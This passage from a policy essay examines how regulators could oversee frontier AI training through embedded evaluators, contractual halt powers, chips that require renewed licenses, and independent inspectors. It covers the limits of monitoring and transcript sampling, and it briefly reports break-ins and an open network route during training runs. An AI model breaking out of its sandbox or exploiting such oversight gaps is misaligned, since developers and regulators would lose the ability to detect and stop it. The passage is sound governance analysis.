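None of these published terms lets an evaluator halt a run. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the dispute to its contact at the company, then to executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full report, but Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A training license would mostly concern unreleased models, so a regulator that relied on the public report would miss the results most relevant to the license.

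If METR's team at OpenAI were examining the run in the example, it might notice the open route in the monitoring records and report it. OpenAI would probably close the route quickly, since it has halted runs over similar faults before. But if OpenAI thought the evaluators were wrong, the evaluators could only argue, and eventually publish whatever OpenAI didn't redact.

Assessors may also have trouble hearing about a problem. An OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo must then involve the company before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired, called Altman's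 promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

Embedded evaluators are still an improvement on testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo now sells its expertise in this kind of work, so it has a financial interest in the argument, but the dates support it.

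Rosenbacke and colleagues would give evaluators a contractual power to stop a short, published list of actions: starting a run above a computing threshold, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a developer facing an expensive stop might withdraw from the contract. A license could have much the same effect by making the halt automatic once an approved evaluator reports a fact specified in the license, such as an open network route. The evaluator would not need any government power, and the developer could not cancel the rule.

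### Chips that need a current license

A regulator could also build the stop into the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, proposed sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. This processor would sit between the chip and the rest of the world, where it could inspect the data and instructions passing in and out. It could refuse to run computations above a threshold without a license that had not expired. For a training run, this might work as follows:

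1. The regulator signs a digital license for a particular cluster, with an end date.
2. The guarantee processors check the signature and the date before they allow a large training job.
3. Before the end date, the developer shows that it is meeting its conditions, and the regulator signs a new license.
4. If the regulator does not sign, the job stops on the end date. Smaller jobs can continue.

The regulator can therefore revoke a license without issuing an order, by declining to renew it and letting it expire. If the developer tried to defy the regulator, its chips would no longer do the work.

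The length of the license determines how quickly training would stop after a breach. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of how often a chip might need an update to keep operating. With a three-month license, a developer that broke a condition on the first day of a 90-day run could finish the run. With a seven-day license, training would stop within a week, after three and a half days on average.

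However, short licenses would make the regulator's own failures expensive. If its signing system were down for the day after the licenses expired, every licensed run would stop, costing the illustrative developer alone $17.8 million. Signing each renewal two days early would give the agency time to fix most faults. Congress would also have to change the rule that keeps a license in force while an agency considers a timely renewal application. Otherwise, the chips could stop a run that the law still allowed.

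The regulator would still need inspectors alongside the hardware. In the example, the guarantee processors might not detect a route that somebody had opened elsewhere in the network. A person or a monitoring system would have to alert the regulator, which could then refuse the next renewal. The processors would be much better at counting computation. They could certify that a model had used less than a stated amount without revealing the exact figure, which would protect some trade secrets.

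Much of this has not been built yet. The enclosure would have to resist attacks by governments and erase its secret keys if anyone opened it. The processor's design would have to be open to inspection, the supply chain would need protection, and thousands of chips would have to combine their records of a single run. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Today's chips don't have the guarantee processor, so a regulator would need another method for as long as developers train on them.

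A government that controlled renewals could also shut down a company it disliked, and more quietly than Commerce did with its June letter to Anthropic. The proposal allows various parties to hold this power, from the chip's owner to a group of states. Requiring published reasons and a quick court review for each refusal to renew would be a sensible minimum.

### Secrecy, independence and too few inspectors

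Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators will take their secrets to competitors. As recently as October 5, the companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. The worry about leaks has some basis. METR, an evaluator, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

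One proposed remedy is to have company employees watch the evaluators work, but that would discourage staff from talking. Another is to bar evaluators from serving two developers at once, which would waste scarce experts. Most of the dispute is about publication, which matters less under a license because an inspector can report everything to the agency in confidence. The agency can then publish the date of each breach and how it responded, so that the public can tell whether it ignored a warning.

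Inspectors' independence depends on who chooses and pays them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends.

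Nuclear operators pay most of the NRC's budget through fees, but they pay the government and cannot choose their inspectors. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add fixed terms for inspectors and a waiting period before they can work for the developer. Inspectors would still rely on the developer's engineers to explain systems that few outsiders understand. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that rules can only reduce this dependence and make it visible.

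The shortage of people may be harder to fix. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He offers no data, but some arithmetic supports him. Anthropic's review in July covered 141,000 evaluation runs. Six people reading 50 transcripts a day each would need 470 working days to read them all. They could read a random sample of 300 in one day, and it would very probably reveal a fault that occurred in 1 percent of runs. But the review initially found three break-ins, and the chance that the sample would include any of them is about 0.6 percent.

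Finding rare incidents requires automated searches, and the inspectors' job is to check that these work. Inspectors could add a few invented break-ins to the transcripts and see whether the developer's system finds them.

Money is a smaller obstacle. Forty inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year, only slightly more than the illustrative developer loses in one day of delay, though Congress would have to permit salaries far above the federal scale. Many of the best candidates already work for the companies they would inspect, and a long waiting period before they could return would deter some. A regulator with few inspectors should rely on logs to enforce computing caps and send its inspectors to the RL runs, where a model has tools and a breach can do damage within hours.
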